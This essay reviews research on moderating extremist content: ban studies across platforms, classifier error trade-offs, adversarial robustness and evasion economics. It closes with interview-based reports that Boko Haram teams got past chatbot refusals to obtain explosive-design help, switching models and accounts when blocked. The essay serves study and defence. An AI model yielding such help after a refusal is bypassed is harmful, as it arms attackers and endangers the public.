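In 2015 a Twitter user called Baqiya Shoutout kept a public list of English-speaking Islamic State supporters so that they could find each other after suspensions. *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter* (Berger and Perez, 2016) used the list to follow the network from June to October. From late August, about 1.8% of the listed accounts disappeared each day, nearly all because Twitter had suspended them. At that rate, roughly two in five would disappear within a month if every account faced the same risk. Supporters kept replacing the lost accounts, but only fast enough to keep the network about the same size.

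Users who kept returning after suspension did much worse. Berger and Perez examined the four users Twitter had suspended most often, and all four lost followers during the study period. Although supporters could get new accounts quickly, these four rarely regained their old audience, even when Twitter left a new account up for several days. Four users are too few to represent the whole network, and some may have tweeted less to avoid attention, although that would also have reduced their reach.

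Twitter then became much stricter. *Disrupting Daesh*, by Conway, Lakhani and colleagues, followed 722 pro-Islamic State accounts between February and April 2017. The median account had 14 followers, compared with 177 for similar accounts in 2014. To avoid suspension, many supporters had swapped jihadist profile pictures for Twitter's default egg and used random letters and numbers as names, but this also made it harder for other supporters to recognise them.

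The Islamic State was losing territory in 2017, which may also have reduced its following. For comparison, the team also tracked 451 accounts that supported other jihadist groups. Twitter suspended more than 25% of the pro-Islamic State accounts within five days of their creation, but less than 1% of the others. The other accounts had 13 times as many followers. This is consistent with suspensions limiting the Islamic State's reach, but the comparison accounts were a convenience sample, and the groups they supported fared differently on the battlefield. The Program on Extremism's *Digital Decay* (2017), which covered 1,782 English-language accounts from February 2016 to May 2017, also found an uneven decline.

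Supporters could still use an account for about a day. On 3 April 2017, Conway and colleagues found 153 accounts linking to that day's official propaganda. All were active at seven the next morning, but only 35% remained by midnight. Supporters could still distribute links by opening new accounts for the next day's releases, but few of these accounts lasted long enough to build a following.

Meta has much better data on what audiences see. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Thomas and Wahedi, who both worked for Meta, studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. They sampled 26,359 people from the organisations' audiences, meaning users who had recently seen several of the removed members' posts or interacted with those members directly.

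The removals happened on different dates, depending on when investigators had enough evidence. Thomas and Wahedi could therefore compare an audience that had just lost its leaders with audiences that had not yet lost theirs. This method, called difference-in-differences, filters out events that affect all audiences equally, such as a surge of hateful posts during the George Floyd protests.

People in these audiences saw an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day before the removals and about 10% fewer afterwards. They saw less hate even when Thomas and Wahedi left out everything the removed members had written, so the loss of those members' posts doesn't fully explain the fall. The audiences also interacted less with one another and posted slightly less hateful content.

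The quarter who had seen the most of an organisation's posts responded at first by viewing and posting more hateful content. Within about two months, they were doing less of both than would have been expected without the removals. Researchers who stopped after a few weeks, or looked only at loyal followers, could have concluded that the bans had backfired.

These results depend on Facebook's own hate-speech classifier. If people had switched to coded language, the classifier would have recorded less hate even if they were as hateful as before. Thomas and Wahedi got similar results by counting slurs and other known phrases, but that method could also miss new code words. They couldn't see what people did on other platforms, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Meta doesn't share the individual-level data.

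*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In these trials, filters made offensive content less visible but did not change how users behaved. This doesn't contradict the Facebook results, because Nextdoor's users are not extremists and filtering posts is milder than removing an organisation's leaders.

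### What committed members do after a ban

A ban might shrink an extremist community but leave the remaining members more active or more hateful. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) tested this by comparing posts from the 120 days before and the 120 days after two Reddit communities moved to their own websites. The communities were r/The_Donald, a pro-Trump forum with a reputation for racism and conspiracy theories, which Reddit restricted in February 2020, and r/Incels, which Reddit banned in November 2017.

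| Immediate change after the move | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | down 55% | down 73% |
| Posts per user per day | up 31% | up 123% |
| Toxic share of posts about the group's usual targets | up 42% | no significant change |

Posts per user rose after the move because casual members dropped out, leaving a larger proportion of heavy posters, not because the bans made committed members more active. The team found people who had used the same name before and after the move, 8,651 from The_Donald and 286 from Incels. These people had been unusually active on Reddit and typically posted less after moving.

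Toxicity on The_Donald still rose under the same check. Among the matched users, the share of posts that Google's Perspective tool rated as highly toxic rose by about a third. But the community posted far less after the move. If the 42% rise had applied to all posts on its new site, the number of toxic posts would still have been about a third lower than before.

That reduction may not have lasted. In the team's fitted trend, daily posts on the new site were back near their old level by late June 2020, though the number of people posting was still well below its old level. Much of the increase followed the killing of George Floyd in May. When the team left out that period, the upward trend disappeared.

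The study also covered only one new website per community, so it missed anyone who went elsewhere. After the ban on r/Incels, for example, another Reddit forum, r/Braincels, became popular. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) examined how users of Voat, a rival site, reacted to Reddit's bans, and it likewise warns that Voat was only one possible destination. It found that how much people talk about moving doesn't always match how active they are at the destination.

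Tracking which sites people visit makes it easier to measure activity across many sites. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) did this for Parler, a social network popular with the American far right. Amazon stopped hosting Parler on 11 January 2021, just after the attack on the US Capitol, and the site stayed offline until 25 February. The study used data from people who were paid to let the Nielsen Company record their browsing, and compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites.

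Parler users on phones became 17.6 percentage points less likely to visit Parler on a given day and 15.9 points more likely to visit another fringe site. Those on computers became 7.4 points less likely to visit Parler and 10.9 points more likely to visit another fringe site. Overall use of fringe sites did not change significantly in either group.

The Reddit and Parler results are compatible. Reddit's bans cut communities off from a huge general audience, and their new websites were harder for outsiders to discover. Parler's users were already on a fringe site, and close substitutes such as Gab and Rumble were already available. The Parler study also counted visits, so it included people who read without posting. But it covered only about six weeks of unusual political unrest, and a shutdown in a quieter period might have had a different effect.

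Closing an entire site can work better when its users have no obvious substitute. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studied a campaign in which several technology companies tried to force a harassment forum offline. The forum had outages for several weeks and returned once the campaigners lost interest, but its traffic, posts and active users were down by about half.

Some banned users do become more active on their new platform. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compared people whom Twitter had banned with similar verified users on Gettr, another fringe network. The main difference was that the banned users were more active on Gettr and more likely to stay, because they had lost Twitter and Gettr mattered more to them. Mitts similarly found that suspended users posted more hate speech on Gab.

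A few people leave the movement. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, studied r/exredpill, a Reddit forum for people trying to leave misogynistic movements. Activity there rose by 88% after Reddit banned r/Braincels in 2019, and by 65% after it banned a similar forum, r/MGTOW, in 2021. Milder restrictions, which left a forum open but hid it from search and recommendations, had no clear effect.

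Russo and colleagues describe bans as a catalyst for deradicalisation, but they estimate that the bans led only 46 extra users from r/Braincels and 21 from r/MGTOW to post in a recovery forum, out of roughly 173,000 who had posted in the two banned forums. The true numbers may be higher, since some people read without posting or change their usernames. But posting in a recovery forum is only a first step, and the study doesn't establish how many users gave up their beliefs.

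Bans can also affect users who weren't banned. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) followed 1,778 Twitter accounts belonging to people who had answered a political survey in 2020. In January 2021, Twitter banned Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts. Immediately afterwards, the news sources that the survey respondents shared became more partisan, by about the difference between the Washington Post and HuffPost. Over the following year, their sources drifted back towards the centre. Similar users on Reddit did not show this pattern.

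By April 2022, though, 443 of the accounts were no longer active, and conservatives were more likely to have left. The drift may therefore partly reflect who stayed on Twitter. Buntain and Snegovaya also say that researchers have not agreed on whether such bans work.

### Does removing posts reduce violence?

None of the studies above measures violence. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether halving a community's posts is worth making each member 10% more toxic. A large audience of sympathisers may matter less for public safety than a few people planning an attack. In *Islamic State's Twitter network is decimated*, Conway and Lakhani warn that supporters who followed the group to Telegram may be more committed than those on Twitter and therefore more dangerous.

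The most direct evidence comes from Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which fines platforms that fail to remove hateful posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that posts about refugees became less inflammatory after the law's introduction. Hate crimes against refugees also fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. For every 100 such crimes expected without the law, a place with exposure one standard deviation above average had about one fewer than a place with average exposure.

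That is a small effect, and it concerns hate crimes in one country. It may not apply to terrorist attacks, which usually take more planning. Attacks are also too rare for this kind of study to detect a modest change. Suppose a country averages four attacks a year and better moderation prevents one a year. The annual total could easily vary between two and six by chance, so noticing the difference would take many years of data. Policing, wars and the groups themselves would all change in that time.

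### What the headline figures leave out

Platforms can count what they remove much more easily than what they miss, and Facebook's 99% proactive rate covers only content it removed. Conway and colleagues noted that when Facebook announced that rate in 2017, it did not publish how much terrorist content it was removing.

Suppose users post 10,000 pieces of banned propaganda in a month. The platform's software finds 1,980 of them, users report another 20, and the platform removes all 2,000. Its proactive rate, the share of removed pieces that the software found, is 99%, but 8,000 pieces are still online. If users report 520 pieces instead of 20, the platform removes 2,500 and only 7,500 stay online, but its proactive rate falls to 79%.

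Removal counts are also ambiguous. Twitter suspended 299,649 accounts for promoting terrorism in the first half of 2017, 20% fewer than in the previous six months. Supporters may have been giving up, or more of them may have been escaping detection. The total also depends on how many accounts each person opens. Twitter closed 75% of these accounts before their first tweet, but a supporter who opens 20 spare accounts and loses them all adds 20 to the total without losing any audience.

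A better measure would be the share of views that go to banned content, which reviewers could estimate by checking a random sample. But terrorist content is rare. If one view in 10,000 were of terrorist propaganda, a sample of 10,000 views would contain about one example, so reviewers would need to check far more to tell whether the share had halved. They would also miss anything disguised well enough to fool them.

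Outside researchers have the opposite problem, called survivor bias, because they can study only accounts that survive long enough for them to find. Twitter suspended 455 (63%) of the 722 accounts that Conway and colleagues followed. But it had closed many others before the team could record them, and Conway and Lakhani put the true loss at probably more than 90%. A loss of exactly 90% would mean that about 1,950 other accounts disappeared before the team could add them.

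The same bias affects evidence about evasion, such as the study of disguised propaganda on TikTok, and can make disguises look more reliable than they are. Studies of bans can err in the other direction, because researchers who follow a banned community to one new website and ignore its members elsewhere will overestimate the ban's effect.

### Why don't platforms just remove more?

If classifiers miss propaganda, a platform could lower the score at which it removes posts. But extremist posts are so rare that even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless posts than banned ones.

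Consider a hypothetical platform with 100 million posts, of which 10,000 break its terrorism rules. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags just 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 9,500 posts correctly and about 100,000 wrongly. Only about 9% of the flagged posts are actually terrorist content. The table compares this with a more cautious setting and a more aggressive one, using invented error rates:

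| Setting | Banned posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.001%) | 6,000 | 1,000 | 86% |
| Middle (catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 9,500 | 100,000 | 9% |
| Aggressive (catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 9,900 | 500,000 | 2% |

The aggressive setting catches 400 more banned posts than the middle one but flags 400,000 more harmless ones. If human reviewers spent one minute checking each flagged post before removing anything, the middle setting would take them about 1,800 hours and the aggressive setting about 8,500. Many platforms would instead let software remove only the highest-scoring posts and accept that it will miss other banned posts. Developers of AI models face a similar trade-off, since stricter safeguards also block more harmless requests.

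Software wrongly flags some people who have good reasons to share extremist material. Ten of the 153 Twitter accounts that linked to Islamic State propaganda on 3 April 2017 were independent, mainstream accounts. If Twitter had automatically suspended everyone who shared those links, about one in 15 suspensions would have been wrong. Conway and colleagues had to exclude journalists and academics from their sample by hand.

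Removing such material can also destroy evidence, because a video of an execution may be both propaganda and a record of a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020) found that about 11% of the social media posts cited as evidence of abuses in the organisation's reports were no longer online. Users may have deleted some of them, but platforms had also removed material of this kind under their rules on terrorism and graphic violence. When software blocks a video before anyone sees it, investigators may never learn that it existed.

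Wrongful removals don't affect everyone equally. A 2022 report that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that, during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Meta also hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results while people were using it to discuss events at the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest in Islam. A contractor had added the hashtag to a block list while working from a US government list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group.

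BSR also found that Meta had left up more rule-breaking content in Hebrew, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Making the Arabic classifier more aggressive would have removed more legitimate Arabic posts and done nothing about the Hebrew ones. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) supports moderation but calls for clear, narrow rules based on existing law. Müller and Schwarz also suggest using language models to soften hateful wording, which they think would distort online debate less than deleting posts. That might help with an abusive comment about refugees, but an Islamic State recruitment video would still be recruitment material with softer wording.

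## Do extremists attack classifiers the way robustness researchers expect?

A classifier that misses 5% of propaganda in an ordinary test can miss far more once people start editing their posts to get past it. Researchers measure this with robust error, which is the error rate after an attacker has made the most damaging allowed change to each input. Let x be a post, y its correct label, f(x) the classifier's decision, and A(x) the set of all versions of the post that the attacker may submit. P stands for the share of posts for which the condition in brackets is true:

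```
ordinary error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]
robust error   = P[ f(x') ≠ y for at least one x' in A(x) ]
```

A post counts toward robust error if any version the attacker is allowed to make gets through, even if the classifier would have caught a thousand others. The attacker may also leave the post unchanged, so robust error can't be lower than ordinary error.

### Which changes are allowed?

Suppose a classifier misses 50 of 1,000 unedited propaganda images, an error of 5%. If attackers are allowed to adjust only the brightness, they might get another 30 through, making the robust error 8%. If they are also allowed to crop the images, they might get 400 more through, raising it to 48%. The classifier is the same in each case, so a robustness figure means little without a list of the allowed changes.

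In the classic laboratory test, the attacker gets an image at random and may change each pixel only very slightly. The attacker usually knows the model's inner workings and can compute its gradient, which shows how brightening or darkening each pixel would change the model's score. Nudging every pixel in the most damaging direction can make the model mislabel an image that looks unchanged to a person.

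Researchers adopted this rule partly for convenience. If no pixel changes much, the correct label stays the same, so software can score any number of altered images without people having to label them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains that Ian Goodfellow, one of its co-authors, helped design the test as a toy problem. He hoped its solutions would also work against other kinds of attack, but they mostly haven't.

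Gilmer and colleagues looked for real situations that matched five different rules about what an attacker may submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can see | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that seems ordinary to a bystander | A sound that secretly gives orders to a voice assistant |
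| Anything that carries the required content | Spam email |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated boxing match will accept a cropped picture because they want to see the fight. The Christchurch video spread under the same rule, since its viewers accepted shaky recordings of a screen. A new recruitment poster is more like spam, because its maker can start from a blank page. A test that allows only tiny changes to an existing poster is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a new one will get past a classifier. None of the five rules covers opening a new account, since that changes who is posting but not the post.

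To show how much the rule matters, Gilmer and colleagues tested a model that classifies handwritten digits and had withstood many attempts to fool it with tiny changes. When they altered the background freely but kept the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, usually within about six tries.

An attacker can even change nothing and hope that the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences against tiny pixel changes make this more likely to work, because they increase the model's error on ordinary images. In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, a model with such a defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Extremist posts are far rarer than that on a large platform, although missing one may do more harm than wrongly flagging a harmless post.

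### What attackers do in practice

Some of the best field evidence on disguised images comes from illicit advertising. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about 4 million images from Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban pornography. Their software looked for pictures containing text or a QR code, then examined each person separately so that disguises elsewhere in the picture would matter less. It found 4,353 explicit adverts that got past at least one of four widely used detectors, and 35.6% of these got past all four.

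The disguises were easy to see. Advertisers had added visual noise to 49% of the images, covered part of the picture in 35%, rotated 25% and blurred 19%, and about a fifth combined at least three techniques. Yuan and colleagues also looked for images that had evaded all four detectors through almost invisible changes, and found none. To test whether their software could detect such images, they generated 200 that evaded Yahoo's detector, and the software detected 196.

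These results show which disguises advertisers used but not how often disguises work, because the researchers counted only images that had already fooled a detector. The problem may also be worse in China, where strict censorship gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures. In a smaller check of 80,000 images on Twitter, the researchers found six disguised ones.

Phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, show a similar pattern. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined pages that a security company's detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 pages to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. Attackers had restyled the company's name, blurred or cropped its logo, or left out the name. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades.

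This sample was unlikely to include a successful computed attack, however, because the company's analysts reviewed only pages with uncertain scores, and such an attack would aim to make the detector confident that the page was safe. Apruzzese and colleagues also picked the 100 pages by eye, which would miss changes too small to see. They acknowledge that they can't be sure how attackers made the pages. In slides for a 2023 conference, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Research on network intrusion has the same gap. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients.

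Extremists' known methods are equally crude: blurred logos, re-recorded videos, new words and replacement accounts. Researchers could miss an invisible change, because the video would look like an unaltered one that the platform had failed to catch. But supporters have little reason to compute such a change when followers accept visible edits and a simple crop can defeat a common perceptual hash. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that knocking over a stop sign is much easier than subtly altering it to fool a self-driving car, and needs no knowledge of machine learning.

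Low-effort methods don't always work. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 kinds of evasion on phishing detectors. Realistic, low-effort attempts reduced the detectors' performance by 3–10%, and some detectors withstood the most realistic ones.

Computed attacks could also become more common if simpler methods stop working. Gmail's defences against malicious attachments use a machine-learning model to identify file types. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attack on one such component can weaken or bypass the whole system. An extremist group would need only one member or sympathiser with the skill to build a tool that others could use.

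A defence can also easily look stronger in laboratory tests than it is. Researchers usually can't find the worst allowed change exactly, so they run a search and report how often it succeeds. A poor search makes a weak defence seem robust. By 2018, researchers using better attacks had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. In evaluations from 2025 and 2026, published defences generally stopped far fewer attacks once attackers could adapt to them, much as rewritten posts defeated most of the moderators in EvoHarmBench.

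### Which changes are worth making?

Robust error includes no penalty for allowed changes, but real attackers have to spend time or money and may lose part of their message. Strategic classification, a theory of how people change their behaviour to get a better decision from a classifier, accounts for these losses. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Strategic Classification* as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, then Contestant changes the input if the better decision is worth more than what Contestant must give up to make the change.

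In their game, acceptance is worth +1 point and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains 2 points. Each change deducts points, so Contestant makes the change that leads to acceptance with the smallest deduction, provided the deduction is less than 2. Jury knows this and tries to choose a classifier whose decisions will still be right after everyone has responded.

Hardt and colleagues use the example of a school that learns children from homes with many books do well. Suppose it wants to admit children whose families own at least 100 books, and a family will buy up to 20 more to win a place. If the school sets the threshold at 100, families with 80 books will buy 20 and get in. If it sets the threshold at 120, only families that already owned at least 100 books will get in.

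The higher threshold restores accuracy, but a family with 100 books now has to buy 20 more. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes this burden on people who were qualified all along. On a social platform, a journalist who covers terrorism might have to crop out a flag or add an explanation to keep a post from being removed, because extremists have learned to imitate news reports.

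The theory suggests that platforms should rely on features that extremists can't easily change. A supporter can respell a word with almost no effort, but removing the link to a propaganda channel may defeat the whole purpose of the post. Hardt and colleagues tested this idea on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using rough estimates of how much revenue spammers would lose by changing different features. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when those estimates were wrong and spammers did only a little gaming.

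Platforms usually keep their classifiers secret, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a reliable defence, since details can leak and outsiders can learn from the classifier's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adapts the game to people who must guess an unpublished classifier from the examples they can see. This is closer to the situation of Islamic State supporters, who watch which videos stay up and copy them.

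Two assumptions of the standard theory fit extremist groups less well. The first is that people are perfectly rational, but a supporter may keep using a disguise out of habit long after it has stopped helping. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to model behaviour more realistically. The second is that each person responds independently, but supporters learn from one another. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) extends the theory to people who imitate their peers.

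### How many attempts can an attacker afford?

If a defence stops 99% of attempts, and we assume for now that attempts are independent, the chance that the first 100 all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success in those 100 attempts. On average, the first success takes 100 attempts.

Now suppose the platform bans each account after five failures. An account has about a 4.9% chance of succeeding before the ban (1 − 0.99^5), so an attacker needs about 20 accounts on average. The table shows how the result changes with the strength of the defence and the strictness of the ban:

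| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Average accounts needed, ban after five failures | Average accounts needed, ban after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 2.4 | 10 |
| 99% | 63% | 20 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 10% | 200 | 1,000 |

Whether 20 accounts is a lot depends on how long each one takes to get. If opening an account takes one minute and each attempt takes two, the average attacker would spend about 3 hours and 40 minutes. If the platform blocked new accounts so well that only hijacked ones worked, and hijacking one took an hour, as one member of the Khattab group estimated, the total would be about 23 hours. Making accounts harder to get would increase the attacker's time more than sixfold without any improvement to the classifier.

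If the platform banned accounts after a single failure, the attacker would need five times as many accounts, but the platform would also ban more ordinary users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless posts, someone who writes 2,000 of them would get two wrong flags on average. If those errors are independent, that person has about a 5% chance of reaching five flags and an 86% chance of getting at least one. A platform could reduce the harm by letting old flags expire or having people review flags before a ban.

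Large platforms make attempts harder in other ways. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include a Meta employee, describe four layers in Facebook's defence against spam. The first checks for automated activity and so blocks attackers who send many test posts. The second checks for fake and hijacked accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth analyses the content itself, using the kind of classifier that robustness researchers usually study.

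A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer of the system caught them. Facebook may also respond differently to identical posts, such as by removing one but only watching the account behind another. An attacker therefore learns less from each experiment and may need to run more of them.

The number of attempts can be a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which teams edited ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page. The winners queried the detectors only 320 times, but they were two experts and submitted their last entry on day 42. The third-placed contestant worked alone and needed 608 queries, but finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team made 9,982 queries, probably by automating most of the process.

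Generative AI reduces the effort each attempt takes. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops in 2024 and early 2025 with 43 specialists, some of whom deal with violent extremism, and asked how AI affects their work. The specialists expected it to increase the scale and speed of attacks, but also to help defenders detect and investigate harmful content. In the example above, cutting the time per attempt from two minutes to ten seconds would reduce the work with new accounts from 3 hours and 40 minutes to under 40 minutes. With hijacked accounts, the total would fall only from about 23 hours to about 20, because getting the accounts takes most of the time.

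### Why attempts aren't independent

The 63% figure assumes that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, but attempts that use the same method tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 1% of methods always work against a classifier and the rest never do. Someone who tries one randomly chosen method 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries 100 different randomly chosen methods has a 63% chance. An attacker who keeps repeating one method is therefore less dangerous than the 63% figure suggests.

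A group that shares its discoveries is much more dangerous. Suppose one supporter finds a method that works after 99 failures, and 50 others copy it successfully. The defence has then stopped 99 of the group's 150 attempts, or 66%. If 1,000 people copy the method instead, the defence has stopped only 9% of attempts. Those who copy it, perhaps from a shared tutorial, don't lose any accounts finding it.

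Gilmer's co-authors disagreed about what this means for measuring security. Most argued that the more mistakes a classifier makes, the easier it should generally be to attack. Goodfellow thought the number of mistakes often matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. By his reasoning, a classifier with scattered errors that nobody can reproduce may be safer than one with the same error rate and a single weakness that attackers can exploit every time.

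The advertisers in Yuan and colleagues' study reused material heavily. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 adverts were disguised versions of the same picture. On Tieba, 251 users posted one advert a total of 4,171 times across 48 forums. But most Tieba adverts appeared only once in the data, so a few widely copied images accounted for much of the repetition.

A shared method keeps working until the platform fixes the weakness, so the speed of the response matters as well as the classifier's error rate. If supporters post 200 copies a day, a fix after one day lets through about 200 posts, and a fix after a week lets through about 1,400. Copying also gives the platform more chances to notice the method, and if everyone is posting the same file, a single new hash can block all further copies. People who apply a general technique to different videos are harder to stop, because the platform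 has to retrain its classifier or change how it matches files.

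## Are extremist groups already getting around the safeguards on AI models?

At least one terrorist group did so repeatedly in 2023 and 2024, according to its former members. Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, had small teams who knew how to get answers that chatbots had been trained not to give. Antonia Juelich, a specialist in terrorism and technology at the University of Cambridge, published the former members' accounts in July 2026 in *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*. Earlier researchers had relied mainly on what jihadists posted in forums and Telegram groups, where AI seemed to be mostly a tool for propaganda.

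### Who taught Boko Haram to use AI?

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions, JAS and the Islamic State-aligned Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She interviewed each person about twice on average, which probably gave her some chance to go back over their accounts. ADF Magazine reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich explained that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still needed to build a lot of trust before people would talk about AI.

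News reports differ on when Juelich conducted her interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026. The later dates are more likely, because eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, which draws on an interview with Juelich, gives 2023 and 2024 as the years when the militants used AI, with one able to describe its use in 2025. Small Wars Journal seems to have confused the dates of the AI use with the dates of the interviews.

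Former ISWAP members said that foreign jihadists came to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025. One session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) reports that a former commander recalled a workshop where trainers he called "the white guys" demonstrated chatbots on a big screen, and where he first saw OpenAI's logo. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, Islamic State operatives also supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions, and kept giving advice for several years. Former JAS members said they had learned from different jihadist contacts.

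Juelich argues that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation spreads technical skills across its network. She interviewed only former members of the Nigerian factions, so this is an inference from how the Islamic State usually works.

Both factions set up AI teams of between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or an AI team, which consulted the models and sent back advice. The teams also managed accounts with several companies. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The Khattab Media Foundation had a similar structure, but it used its accounts to publish propaganda rather than to get advice.

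### What did the group ask?

Many of the questions would have looked harmless to a filter. When soldiers dug trenches around their bases, ISWAP members remembered a film in which motorcycles jumped over bridges, and they asked AI how to do it. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. One former member said they could jump the trenches the next time they attacked. Training a model to refuse every question about motorcycle stunts would be impractical.

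Commanders also used AI to identify captured weapons, fix faulty ones and work out why an attack had gone badly. One former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60. He said the group had learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes made more sense.

Former members said that chatbots had also helped them with requests that safeguards are meant to block, such as designing new explosive devices and making existing bombs more powerful. The models sometimes refused, but the interviewees described the restrictions as "manageable rather than prohibitive". Trained users could often get an answer anyway. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander said. When they couldn't, they asked the foreign trainers for help or tried another company's model. If a company suspended an account, they switched to another account.

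### How reliable are the interviews?

The interviewees were recalling events from months or years earlier, and some may have had reasons to distort their accounts. A man who built bombs may find it easier to say that AI suggested the design than that he thought of it himself. Someone hoping for lenient treatment may want to seem well informed, and anyone interviewed about AI may overstate its role.

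Former members of both ISWAP and JAS described outside training and dedicated AI teams. The two factions are rivals and had different trainers, so it is less likely that the accounts were wholly invented. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to uncover. The accounts also include unflattering details, such as the deaths of the 18 motorcyclists, that someone boasting about the group's technical skill would probably have left out.

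Chat logs would be better evidence than memories because they would show exactly what members asked, how often the model refused and whether its answers were correct. A commander may remember that his team got past refusals, but he is unlikely to know whether it did so nine times in ten or once in ten.

It is harder still to establish how much difference AI made. Researchers call the help a model gives beyond what a person could find by ordinary searching "uplift." Juelich's study does not measure uplift, and HSToday notes that it does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. One passage quoted by ASIS International comes close to that claim, arguing that several improvements together allowed operations, such as coordinated drone attacks at multiple sites, that no single one would have made possible. But AI may not have been the source of every improvement.

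The foreign trainers are another possible source. Juelich found that knowledge of AI was spreading through the same channels that had long spread weapons skills, drone expertise and battlefield tactics. If a faction's bombs improved after the trainers arrived, the trainers' experience could explain the change just as well as the chatbots could. Attacking in small units is also an old guerrilla tactic, which a commander could have learned from a book.

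Juelich told AFP that jihadists had long been able to learn from the internet and experienced commanders, but could now get step-by-step instructions and ask specific questions. This could plausibly make them more capable, because fighters can't ask a manual follow-up questions about a particular captured weapon. But to measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar units with and without AI, which nobody can arrange in a war.

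The interviews are also mostly about models that companies have since replaced. AI companies told the New York Times in July 2026 that their safety measures had improved significantly since 2024. ASIS International considers that debatable and cites several outside tests, including Tech Against Terrorism's checks of how models answer prompts drawn from real terrorism cases. Juelich did not examine whether the methods her interviewees described would still work.

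### Lone users who simply ask

A person planning an attack alone has no trainers and no team to manage accounts. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, has tracked more than 30 attacks and plots involving AI, linked to more than 70 deaths. The German broadcaster DW mentions attacks and foiled plots in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland and Austria.

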